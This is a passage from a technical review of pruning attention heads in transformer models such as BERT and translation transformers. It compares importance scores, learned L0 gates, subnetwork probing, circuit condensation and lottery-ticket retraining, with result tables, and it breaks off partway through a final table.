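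Michel and colleagues adopted the same normalisation, but it removes real differences between layers along with the artificial ones. For example, if the heads in one layer have raw scores of 3 and 4 and those in another have 0.3 and 0.4, both layers end up with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. If the first layer really matters ten times as much, the final ranking does not show it.

### How many heads can go

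Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10% of the total, lowest scores first, and did not retrain the model. They could remove about 20% of the heads of the large translation model, and about 40% of the heads of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, without a noticeable loss in performance. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. On some other tasks they could remove more of BERT's heads, up to 60% on SST-2 and 50% on CoLA and MRPC.

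These limits were read from curves, and "noticeable" is open to some interpretation. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, repeated the test with publicly available fine-tuned copies of BERT-base and added a comparison with random removal. The table gives their results on the same measures as before.

| Task | All heads | 10% removed by score | 30% removed by score | 50% removed by score | 50% removed at random |
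|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.57 | 84.04 | 82.25 | 78.67 | 67.32 |
| SST-2 | 92.43 | 91.74 | 89.56 | 87.27 | 78.74 |
| CoLA | 76.69 | 77.21 | 73.17 | 59.48 | 61.02 |
| MRPC | 91.35 | 90.65 | 89.37 | 86.52 | 72.53 |

Ranking clearly helps on three of the four tasks once half the heads are removed. But MNLI accuracy had already fallen by 2.3 points with 30% of heads removed, and SST-2 accuracy fell by 5.2 points at 50%, a level Michel and colleagues had found harmless. On CoLA, removing half the heads by score did slightly more damage than removing half at random. Guessing also seems to score 50 on the CoLA scale, since some of the worst pruned models scored 50 or very close to it. If so, pruning by score eliminated well over half of the model's advantage over guessing. Choi and colleagues used a calibration set of only 32 examples for their own method, which includes the head importance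 score, so noisy estimates may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

Michel and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the change in BLEU or accuracy when each was removed alone. This took longer and gave worse results than the gradient score, which is surprising because the gradient score only estimates the effect of removal. They did not explain the difference, but there are two plausible reasons. First, accuracy can miss small effects that show up in the loss, as in Huang's copying task. Second, a ranking by signed differences starts with the heads whose removal seemed to help. Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning their image network by the signed change in loss preserved less accuracy than pruning by the smallest absolute change, even though both rankings came from real removals. They thought large changes make the network unstable as they accumulate, even if each one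 is an improvement by itself.

The number of heads that could be removed also depended on the type of attention. Michel and colleagues pruned each type separately in the translation model. When they removed 80% of the heads that attend within the source sentence, or 80% of those that attend within the translation, the model still scored around 30 BLEU, compared with about 36 for the full model. When they removed more than 60% of the heads that attend from the translation to the source, performance collapsed. Normalising by layer hides this difference, so a ranking that accounted for it might have let them remove more than 20% of the model's heads.

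Setting masks to zero does not make a model faster, because the computer still does the multiplications. Michel and colleagues measured speed after deleting half of BERT's heads. With 16 or 64 sentence pairs per batch, the smaller model processed 17.5% more examples per second. With one pair at a time, the gain was 1.9%, which is within the measurement error. Attention accounts for only about a third of the model's parameters, so deleting half the heads removes roughly a sixth of them. The speed gain also required removing 50% of the heads, but on MNLI only 40% could be removed without noticeable loss.

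### When the differences between heads appear

Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-to-English model and repeated the pruning test after each epoch, or pass through the training data, to see when some heads become dispensable. During the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the unpruned model's BLEU score at that epoch.

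They concluded that heads start out about equally important and that the important ones emerge early in training, though not immediately. The early results may also mean that heads already differ but the gradient score does not yet reflect it. Comparing against random removal at each epoch would show whether the ranking carried any information early on. The experiment also covers only one small translation model, so it does not show when BERT's heads start to differ in importance, or whether this happens during pre-training or fine-tuning.

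### The usual summary of these results

Michel and colleagues found that they could remove most heads individually. When they removed heads together without retraining the model, they had to keep the majority to avoid what they called catastrophic drops in performance. On MNLI, they had to keep about 60% of BERT's heads. Later papers often compress these findings into one sentence. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), for example, cites Michel and colleagues for the finding that "many heads are redundant, and pruning them causes little performance degradation". This is true of many heads, but readers could easily take it as a claim about most of them.

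The sharp fall shows that BERT fails when heads are removed in this particular order. It does not prove that BERT needs so many heads, because removing a different set of the same size might have worked. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) removed about four fifths of BERT's heads without retraining, leaving 27 of 144, judging by the reported parameter counts. Accuracy on a financial sentiment task fell from 96.82% to 90.08%. That loss is not small, and the task may be easier than MNLI, but the model was far from collapse. The results of Michel and colleagues are therefore best read as a lower limit on how many heads one can remove.

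### Scoring attention links

The head importance score depends on the slope at a single point, where all heads are fully on. This is why it found neither head in the OR gate described earlier, where the output stays at 1 as long as either head is on. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, used slopes from a whole range of points instead. They also scored something smaller than a head, namely the attention link from one token to another within a head. Their formula is

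Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα

A contains the attention weights of all heads in one layer, and Aₕ contains those of head h. F(αA) is the model's output, such as the probability of the right label, when every weight in A is multiplied by α. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. As α goes from 0 to 1, attention in that layer goes from off to normal, and each link's score is its weight times the average slope of F with respect to that weight. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. The general technique, integrated gradients, came from earlier work on scoring a network's inputs.

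Integrated gradients find both heads in the OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). With both heads scaled by α, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The slope with respect to either head is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each head scores ½. In an AND gate, ReLU(x + y − 1), the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so each head also scores ½. The scores show that both heads matter, but not whether the model needs both or only one. Because the method scales one layer at a time, it would also miss a backup head in a different layer, since that head stays on throughout.

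Hao and colleagues pruned heads to test whether the scores identify what the model uses. They scored each head by its strongest link, averaged over 200 held-out examples, and compared three rankings on BERT-base fine-tuned for MNLI, SST-2, MRPC and RTE, a smaller entailment task. Their ranking did much better than one based on how much accuracy drops when each head is removed alone, and about as well as the head importance score. With only 10% of the heads left on MNLI, they report about 60% accuracy for their method and about 40% for the head importance score. Guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. The graph's caption and the text disagree about which curve belongs to which method, which makes this advantage less certain.

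We also can't tell from the comparison whether averaging the slopes helped, because the two scores differ in other ways. One uses a head's strongest link and the probability of the right label, while the other uses the head's whole output and the loss.

Other tests support the link scores more directly. Attention weights alone were a poor guide to what mattered for the prediction. In one example, tokens attended strongly to the marker that separates two sentences, but those links contributed little. Hao and colleagues also inserted words from the highest-scoring links into other inputs. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs cut accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.80%, so the model evidently relied far too much on these words.

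A head's importance depended on the task. Head scores were strongly correlated between MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all involve comparing two sentences, but the important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. A ranking from a model fine-tuned for one kind of task is therefore not a reliable guide to which heads matter for a very different one.

Hao and colleagues also joined the strongest links from successive layers into trees that trace how information from the input words reaches the final prediction. These trees somewhat resemble circuits, but their nodes are tokens. Because the method first adds together the scores of all heads in a layer, a tree shows that information may have passed from one word to another, but not which head carried it.

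### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking assigns one number to each head, so it cannot represent interactions between heads. If we remove both heads in the worked example, the prediction falls to 0 and the mean loss rises by 1.00. The increases from removing each head separately add up to only 0.52. The remaining 0.48 comes from the pair term in the Taylor series, which Le Cun and colleagues left out and the first-order score also omits.

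Because heads interact, the ranking also goes out of date as pruning proceeds. Guo and Sheridan showed that removing one head from BERT changes the gradients in other layers too, so they remove the lowest-scoring head, recompute all the scores, and repeat. They use a different score, the product of the gradient sizes for the head's query, key and value matrices. Their method beat random removal and a fixed ranking by how widely each head spreads its attention. But they did not test a fixed ranking by their own score, so we do not know how much of the gain came from updating the scores. Even with updates, the method considers one removal at a time, so it measures a head's importance with all other heads held fixed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes this from the importance a head has when the others can adapt to its absence, as they can when gates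 and heads are trained together by gradient descent.

The absolute value hides the direction of a head's effect. In the worked example, turning head 1 down slightly would raise the loss on one example and lower it on the other, and both effects count toward the head's importance. Choi and colleagues consider this a reasonable precaution because it discourages removing any head with a large effect. But someone trying to explain the model needs to know the direction. In the indirect-object circuit, Name Mover Heads raise the score of the name they attend to and Negative Name Mover Heads lower it, yet both could rank near the top of the same list.

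The list also does not show what a head computes or where its output goes. S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the queries of the Name Movers, but high scores for both groups would not reveal that connection. Conversely, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* that interpreting a head's role does not help much in deciding whether to prune it.

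To find out which component feeds which, the experimenter has to put masks on the connections. Mozer and Smolensky had already suggested attaching a coefficient to each connection in their small networks and computing the same derivative, but each of those connections was a single weight, not a path between two heads.

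## Learning which heads to keep

A ranking scores each head with all the others switched on, so it can go wrong when an experimenter removes several heads together. Another approach is to treat pruning as optimisation, putting an adjustable gate on every head and letting gradient descent search for settings that keep the loss low with few heads on. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did this with translation transformers. Their gate gᵢ has the same setting for every sentence. It multiplies the output of head i, like the mask of Michel and colleagues, but training sets its value.

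### A price for each head

Minimising the loss alone would close few gates, so there has to be a penalty for every head that stays on. The L₀ penalty counts the gates that are not zero:

L₀(g₁, …, gₙ) = Σᵢ [gᵢ ≠ 0]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent cannot use this count because moving a gate from 1 to 0.5, or even to 0.01, leaves the count unchanged, so the slope there is zero. At 0 the count jumps and has no slope.

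A common substitute is the L₁ penalty, which adds up the sizes of the gates and has a useful slope. But it also shrinks the gates of useful heads. If the weights can change too, training can lower the penalty without removing any heads, because halving a gate and doubling that head's block of the output matrix leaves the head's contribution unchanged.

### Gates drawn at random

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, made each gate random and penalised the probability that it is not zero. If each gate is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, the expected number of open gates is Σ pᵢ, which changes smoothly with each pᵢ. But the loss depends on the sampled gates, and a slight change in pᵢ usually leaves the sample unchanged, so backpropagation through the loss gives no useful gradient for pᵢ.

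Louizos and colleagues therefore designed the *hard concrete distribution*, whose draws are often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also fall in between:

u ~ Uniform(0, 1)

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

g = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only log α, which differs from gate to gate. Louizos and colleagues fixed β at 2/3, γ at −0.1 and ζ at 1.1. With these values, the formula for s̄ stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1). The last step clips everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1.

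Suppose that log α = 0 and the random number u is 0.3. Then log 0.3 − log 0.7 = −0.847, and dividing by 2/3 gives −1.271. The sigmoid of that is 0.219, which the stretch turns into 0.219 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.163. This needs no clipping, so the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.163. If u had been 0.05, the stretched value would have been −0.086, and clipping would have set the gate to exactly 0.

The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

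P(g ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

With the constants above, this is σ(log α + 1.6). The table shows how the gate behaves as log α changes.

| log α | Gate when u = 0.3 | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of a value in between | Chance of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 0.163 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

All the randomness is in u, so for any given u the gate is an ordinary function of log α, and backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with log α. A clipped gate gives no gradient, but Voita and colleagues drew new gates for every batch of training data, so a gate clipped in one batch may give a gradient in another.

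### The combined loss

Voita and colleagues trained their models on the sum of the usual translation loss and the expected number of open gates:

L(θ, φ) = L_xent(θ, φ) + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0 | φᵢ))

Here θ is the model's weights, φᵢ is the trainable parameter of gate i, and L_xent is the cross-entropy loss on the translations. The coefficient λ is the penalty for each head the model keeps. Roughly, a head stays if removing it would raise L_xent by more than λ. Repeating the training with different values of λ gives models with different numbers of heads.

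The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, although opening a gate fully never lowers the penalty. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise. At log α = 0, a head's contribution changes size from batch to batch, which makes it unreliable as an input to later layers. Raising log α to 3 increases the share of draws in which the gate is exactly 1 from 17% to 80%, and adds only 0.16λ to the penalty. For a head that contributes nothing, lowering log α reduces the penalty without making the model's predictions worse.

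Coin-flip gates allow a cleaner version of the argument. If everything else is fixed, the expected total for one gate is

p × (loss with the head) + (1 − p) × (loss without it) + λp

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at p = 0 or p = 1, unless the line is flat. After training, Voita and colleagues set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable, and ran the model as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

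Learned gates also handle some interactions that defeat a ranking. In the OR gate described earlier, losing either head costs nothing, but losing both raises the loss by some amount D. If the heads are on with probabilities p and q, the expected total is

D(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q)

As long as λ is smaller than D, the minimum has one head on and the other off. Keeping only one head is right for someone who wants a smaller model, but someone who wants to explain the original model would miss a second head that does the same work. This fits the result of Conmy and colleagues, in which a method that learns masks recovered only one of the two inputs.

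### Results in translation models

The main experiments used English-to-Russian models with six encoder layers of eight heads each. Voita and colleagues trained one model on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a yearly translation competition, and another on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. They first trained each model to convergence without gates. They then added gates to the 48 encoder heads and trained the gates and the encoder's weights together. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the work of the removed heads.

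On WMT, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On OpenSubtitles, removing all but four lowered it by 0.25. With only four heads left, at least two of that encoder's six layers had no attention and processed each word separately. Subtitles are an easier case, averaging 8 tokens per sentence compared with 24 in the WMT data.

The decoder in these experiments still had all its heads, including 48 that attend to the source sentence and can help combine source words. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention, the model needed a larger share of its heads. The table gives the number left in the encoder, in the decoder's attention to its own translation, and in its attention to the source. The last column is for models with the same layout of heads, trained from random weights.

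| Data | Heads left of each kind | Total | BLEU after pruning | BLEU from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 29.6 (unpruned) | – |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 32.4 (unpruned) | – |
| OpenSubtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

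On WMT, the whole model kept 40% of its heads and lost about a quarter of a BLEU point, whereas the encoder alone had kept 21% of its heads with a smaller loss. Michel and colleagues had to keep far more, removing only about 20% of their translation model's heads before performance visibly dropped. But Voita and colleagues used a different model and method of choosing heads, and also trained the weights further, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

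The further training matters most for interpretation. When weights can change, surviving heads and the encoder's MLPs may take on work they did not do before. Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The result therefore shows that training can turn the original model into a good translator with ten encoder heads, but not that the original model relied on only ten.

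### Separating selection from retraining

In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) compared both kinds of pruning on BERT-base, using MNLI. Their own method also learns an importance weight for each head, but the experimenter sets the number of heads to keep, K, in advance. At each training step, the method adds random noise to the logarithms of the importance weights and selects the K heads with the highest results. The selection is soft at first, with gates between 0 and 1, and gradually hardens.

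Li and colleagues ran this method in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned BERT first, then froze its weights and learned the selection. In the other, they learned the selection while fine-tuning the weights. They also tested the gates of Voita and colleagues, while training the weights, and the head importance score, which they recomputed as they removed heads. The table gives accuracy on the mismatched MNLI texts.

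| Heads left of 144 | Importance score, weights frozen | Learned selection, weights frozen | Voita's gates, weights trained | Learned selection, weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 82.47 | 82.95 | 83.93 | 83.48 |
| 48 | 79.26 | 79.10 | 83.24 | 83.22 |
| 24 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.02 | 81.54 |
| 12 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 76.91 | 79.74 |
| 1 | 34.28 | 43.28 | 62.09 | 61.79 |

With 48 or more heads left, learning which heads to keep while the weights stayed frozen was not consistently better than using the importance score, and with 60 it was two points worse. With 24 left, it was 23 points better, so the collapse that Michel and colleagues saw in BERT came partly from removing the wrong heads. Training the weights as well added another 11 points at 24 heads and 23 points at 12, though some of those gains may have come from keeping different heads.

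The last row is the clearest sign that joint training produces a new model. A BERT with a single attention head reached about 62% accuracy when the weights could adapt, but no single head of the fine-tuned BERT came close to that in the frozen tests. The run with 12 heads also suggests this, because accuracy kept rising after the selection stopped changing at 14,000 steps, as the weights adjusted to the remaining heads.

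Li and colleagues also found λ an awkward way to control the number of heads. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number kept from 30 to 11, while at some other values raising it left more heads. However low they set it, they never kept more than 117. To compare the methods at equal sizes, they had to add or remove a few heads by hand.

### Masks over frozen weights

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used the same hard concrete gates to study what BERT learns in pre-training. Researchers usually study this by *probing*, or training a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to predict, say, each word's part of speech. But if the classifier succeeds, it may have learned the task itself. Subnetwork probing instead searches for a part of BERT that does the task. It keeps the pre-trained weights frozen and trains only the masks and an output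 layer that converts BERT's final vectors into labels.

These masks apply to weights, not heads. By default, each mask covers one column of 768 weights in a matrix, and Cao and colleagues call each such column a neuron. They kept the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it constant.

The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on grammatically, and how) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated each test on a BERT with random weights in all its layers, and again on one that also had random word embeddings. A good probe should do well on the real BERT and badly on the random ones. They compared subnetworks with fine-tuning and with a conventional probe (an MLP with one hidden layer).

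| Task and method | Pre-trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech: subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech: MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Part of speech: fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing: subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing: MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing: fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
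| Names: subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names: MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Names: fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Subnetworks beat the MLP probe on the pre-trained model in all three tasks. Parsing gives the most convincing result, because the subnetwork scored ten points higher than the MLP on pre-trained BERT and about the same as the MLP on BERT with random layers. Cao and colleagues also report that subnetworks do worse than the MLP probe on random models, as they should, but this is clear only for named-entity recognition when all the weights are random. In part-of-speech tagging, the subnetwork did slightly better than the MLP on both random models.

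Fine-tuning reached 79% on parsing even with random layers, so its 90% on the pre-trained BERT is weak evidence of what the model learned in pre-training. The same objection applies to any pruning method that trains the weights.

Freezing the weights does not fully remove the objection, because choosing a mask is a kind of training. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, learned an on-off mask for each weight in ten of BERT's twelve layers without changing any weights. The masked models matched fine-tuned ones on eleven tasks; on SST-2, for example, they scored 93.2% against 93.3%. Masks can also produce abilities in networks that have never been trained. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports masks that make a random network recognise handwritten digits far better than chance, and *What's Hidden in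 a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes masked random networks that match a trained one.

The more masks there are, the more room training has to build something new. Zhao and colleagues had about 71 million on-off choices, whereas whole-head masks for BERT-base offer only 144. Cao and colleagues tested the effect by giving many weights a shared mask. Even with a single mask for each of 72 weight matrices, subnetworks did well on parts of speech and parsing, while the MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. Seventy-two on-off choices cannot hold much knowledge of grammar, although the output layer, which both methods train, can hold some. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the masking method, with the same formulas.

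### Retraining on purpose

If the aim is a circuit that people can check, changing the weights may be worth the cost. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains a model so that one chosen behaviour runs through fewer connections. The method puts masks on edges and applies counterfactual ablation to the closed ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with gradients averaged over a range of mask values.
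2. Remove the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the pruned model's outputs are close to the original model's.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts other text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

The adapter learns to match the original model's probabilities, not the correct answers. Training on correct answers could let the adapter relearn the task using whatever parts of the model were left.

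Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than one found in the unmodified model with the same kind of gradient score, by a factor of 8.1 on average. To check whether the weight changes were responsible, Senthil Kumar ran the same search without the adapter. These circuits were larger than those found with the adapter in 29 of 32 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so the reduction in size came mostly from retraining rather than a better search.

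The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small shows the trade-off, because Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 heads by hand. At the same accuracy, the frozen search returned 61 heads, including 25 of the 26, while condensation returned 24 heads, including 17 of the 26. Condensation kept all three Name Mover Heads but lost three of the eight backups and the entire previous-token stage. The frozen circuit is therefore the better guide to everything that GPT-2 small uses, although it includes 36 heads with no known role. The condensed circuit has far fewer such heads, but someone who took it for the original mechanism would miss the previous-token stage.

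Small circuits can be tested more strictly. For 19 circuits of at most 13 edges, Senthil Kumar tried every subset and found that 11 of the circuits had no smaller subset that still worked. The smallest of the matching frozen circuits had 68 edges, far too many to try every subset.

The condensed circuits also stayed fairly close to the original models, choosing the same answer on 96.5% of test examples in the median run. The frozen search had already picked out nearly all their edges. But matching outputs do not guarantee the same internal computation, and the adapted models had become somewhat worse at other things, with a median rise of 9% in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

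Senthil Kumar also tried a method closer to that of Voita and colleagues, training the edge gates and the adapter together under an L₀ penalty. In 20 of the 32 cases, no setting produced a circuit that preserved both the task and general performance, although most cases had only five settings to choose from. But on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, joint training found a valid circuit with just 5 edges, compared with 58 for condensation. Five edges can connect at most ten components, so this circuit cannot copy the 26-head mechanism that GPT-2 small had before training.

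## Repeating the pruning and retraining what is left

Most of the experiments so far produced one list of heads for one trained model. If such a list describes how BERT does a task, a second run should give much the same list, and the heads not on it should be of little use. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested both expectations in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* and found little support for either.

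The list of surviving heads can differ between runs for three reasons. Fine-tuning with another random seed produces a different model, which may rely on different heads. Many heads may have nearly equal scores, so tiny differences decide which survive. Or a single model may contain several sets of heads that can each do the task. In that case no single list could be the right one, whereas near-ties would only mean that the scores are too coarse to separate the heads.

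### Good, random and bad subnetworks

The study's title refers to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. Under this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that reaches the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. Prasanna and colleagues started from BERT's pre-trained weights instead of random ones.

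They fine-tuned BERT-base on all nine GLUE tasks with five seeds each, where the seed set the random starting weights of the new output layer. For each fine-tuned model they computed every head's importance score and the same kind of score for every MLP. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring MLP, recomputed the scores, and repeated this as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Then they tried removing more heads alone, and more MLPs alone. They called what remained, usually 50 to 70% of the model, the "good" subnetwork.

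For comparison, they built two more subnetworks of the same size. One consisted of randomly chosen components. The other, the "bad" subnetwork, consisted of everything that pruning had removed, plus enough random components from the good subnetwork to reach that size. If the good subnetwork is 60% of the model, pruning removed only 40%, so a third of the bad subnetwork comes from the good one.

Prasanna and colleagues first tested each subnetwork with the weights of the fine-tuned model. They then reset it to BERT's pre-trained weights, fine-tuned it again with the other components still switched off, and retested it. The table gives averages over the five seeds, with the score before retraining on the left of each arrow. CoLA scores are Matthews correlations and the rest are accuracies.

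| Task | Always giving the most common label | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.80 |
| QNLI | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.86 |
| CoLA | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.41 |
| MRPC | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.43 → 0.68 |

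Before retraining, the good subnetwork scored highest and the bad one lowest on all five tasks. Retraining closed much of the gap, and all of it on MNLI. On MRPC, however, the random and bad subnetworks only became as accurate as a program that always gives the same answer.

Across all nine tasks, the retrained bad subnetworks averaged 0.67. Two BiLSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, had averaged 0.66 and 0.68, and full BERT averaged about 0.76. The comparison with the BiLSTMs varied widely by task. The bad subnetwork beat the weaker BiLSTM by 14 points on MNLI and lost to it by 10 on MRPC. Training for six passes through the data instead of three did not change the subnetworks' average.

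### What success after retraining shows

Before retraining, the bad subnetwork was right 60% of the time on MNLI, which measures what it could do inside the fine-tuned model. The second round of fine-tuning began again from the pre-trained weights, so the 80% accuracy belongs to a separate model. It is evidence that this portion of BERT is a good place to start learning the task, not that the original fine-tuned model contained a spare mechanism with that accuracy.

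*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* points out that if the remaining heads change too much during retraining, they no longer correspond one to one to the original heads. Findings about the retrained heads then may not hold for the originals.

Part of the retrained score does not depend on pre-training. Prasanna and colleagues also trained subnetworks of the same size in a BERT with random weights. These averaged 0.52, compared with 0.42 for always giving the most common label. On MNLI they reached 0.63. The pre-trained weights in the bad subnetwork therefore added about 15 points on average, and the rest came from the task's training data.

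Budhraja and colleagues removed heads from BERT at random, without using importance scores, and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs. With half the heads removed, MNLI accuracy fell from 83.69% to 83.02%, and the average drop over four tasks was under one point. With 90% removed, MNLI accuracy was still 75.08%. Choi and colleagues had also removed half of BERT's heads at random, but without retraining, and their MNLI accuracy was 67.32%.

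Retraining makes just as much difference in translation. When Michel and colleagues removed more than 60% of the heads that attend from the translation to the source, without retraining, performance collapsed. Budhraja and colleagues removed 75% of these heads from a different translation model, along with about half of the others, and trained it for 30 more epochs. The pruned model scored 28.78 BLEU, compared with 29.09 for the full model. Heads that a trained model relies on heavily can thus be replaceable if the model is trained further after pruning.

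They also tested whether it helps to spare the layers that earlier studies had found most important. With half the translation model's heads removed, sparing those layers gave 29.01 BLEU and pruning them hardest gave 29.35. Location did matter somewhat in BERT, where removing all the heads from the middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons. No particular heads seemed to compensate for the removed ones, since the average change in attention weights differed by less than 10% between any two layers.

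### Masks on individual weights

Random selection works much worse for individual weights than for heads. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, fine-tuned BERT on a task, removed the 10% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their pre-trained values, and repeated the cycle. They found winning tickets on every task they tried, after removing 40% to 90% of the weights.

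On MNLI, a subnetwork with 70% of its weights removed reached 82.6% after training, compared with 82.4% for full BERT. A random mask of the same size reached 67.5%, and the subnetwork's own mask applied to random weights reached 61.0%. Prasanna and colleagues found the same contrast when they pruned individual weights, and their bad subnetworks averaged only 0.51 after retraining. One likely reason is that deleting weights at random damages every head, while deleting heads at random leaves the remaining heads intact.

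Chen, Frankle and colleagues then took masks found on one task and trained the subnetworks on others. With 70% of the weights removed, only three of the eleven masks transferred fully to more than two other tasks. The mask from BERT's pre-training task, predicting hidden words, worked as well on each task as the mask found on that task. If a loss of 2.5 points is acceptable, seven of the eleven masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks.

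A mask that works for every task is useful for making BERT smaller, but it cannot show what is special about how BERT handles any one task. Because every subnetwork was trained after pruning, these results too concern what the weights can learn.

### Which heads survive every seed

To measure how far the five seeds agreed on which heads to keep, Prasanna and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

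A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. If half the heads survive in every run, two unrelated runs would agree on 50% of the heads, and these kappas correspond to agreement on about 58 to 66%.

In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article in The Gradient about the same study, Rogers also reported that survival had a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.55 across seeds for about 70% of the heads. With five yes-or-no outcomes, the standard deviation falls in that range whenever a head survives some runs but not others. So only about 30% of the heads had the same outcome in every run.

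Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability to near-ties. At any pruning step, most heads and MLPs had low scores, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well. If twenty heads have almost the same score and ten must go, a very small change in the scores can change which ten are removed. This effect can build up because each removal alters the scores for the next step. Whether a head survives also depends on what else has been pruned. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, the model needed 22% of them to keep 90% of its performance, but when they pruned MLPs as well, it needed 49% of the heads.

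The Gradient article gives two possible explanations for the near-ties. Most components may be redundant, so that nearly any subset contains the same information, or they may differ in ways the scores are not sensitive enough to detect. Before retraining, random subnetworks scored 8 to 29 points lower than good ones of the same size on the five tasks in the table, which counts against complete redundancy.

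Every seed produced its own fine-tuned BERT, so the experiment cannot separate near-ties in the scores from real differences between the models. Isolating the near-ties would require computing a single fine-tuned model's scores on different samples of text.

Some heads and MLPs did survive all five seeds on a task, and Prasanna and colleagues called them super-survivors. On most tasks they held about 10 to 26% of the model's weights, and after retraining the loss in performance was only about 10 points on average. The table compares super-survivors with random and bad subnetworks of the same size. It includes two more GLUE tasks, QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are, scored by a correlation).

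| Task | Super-survivors before retraining | Super-survivors retrained | Random retrained | Bad retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
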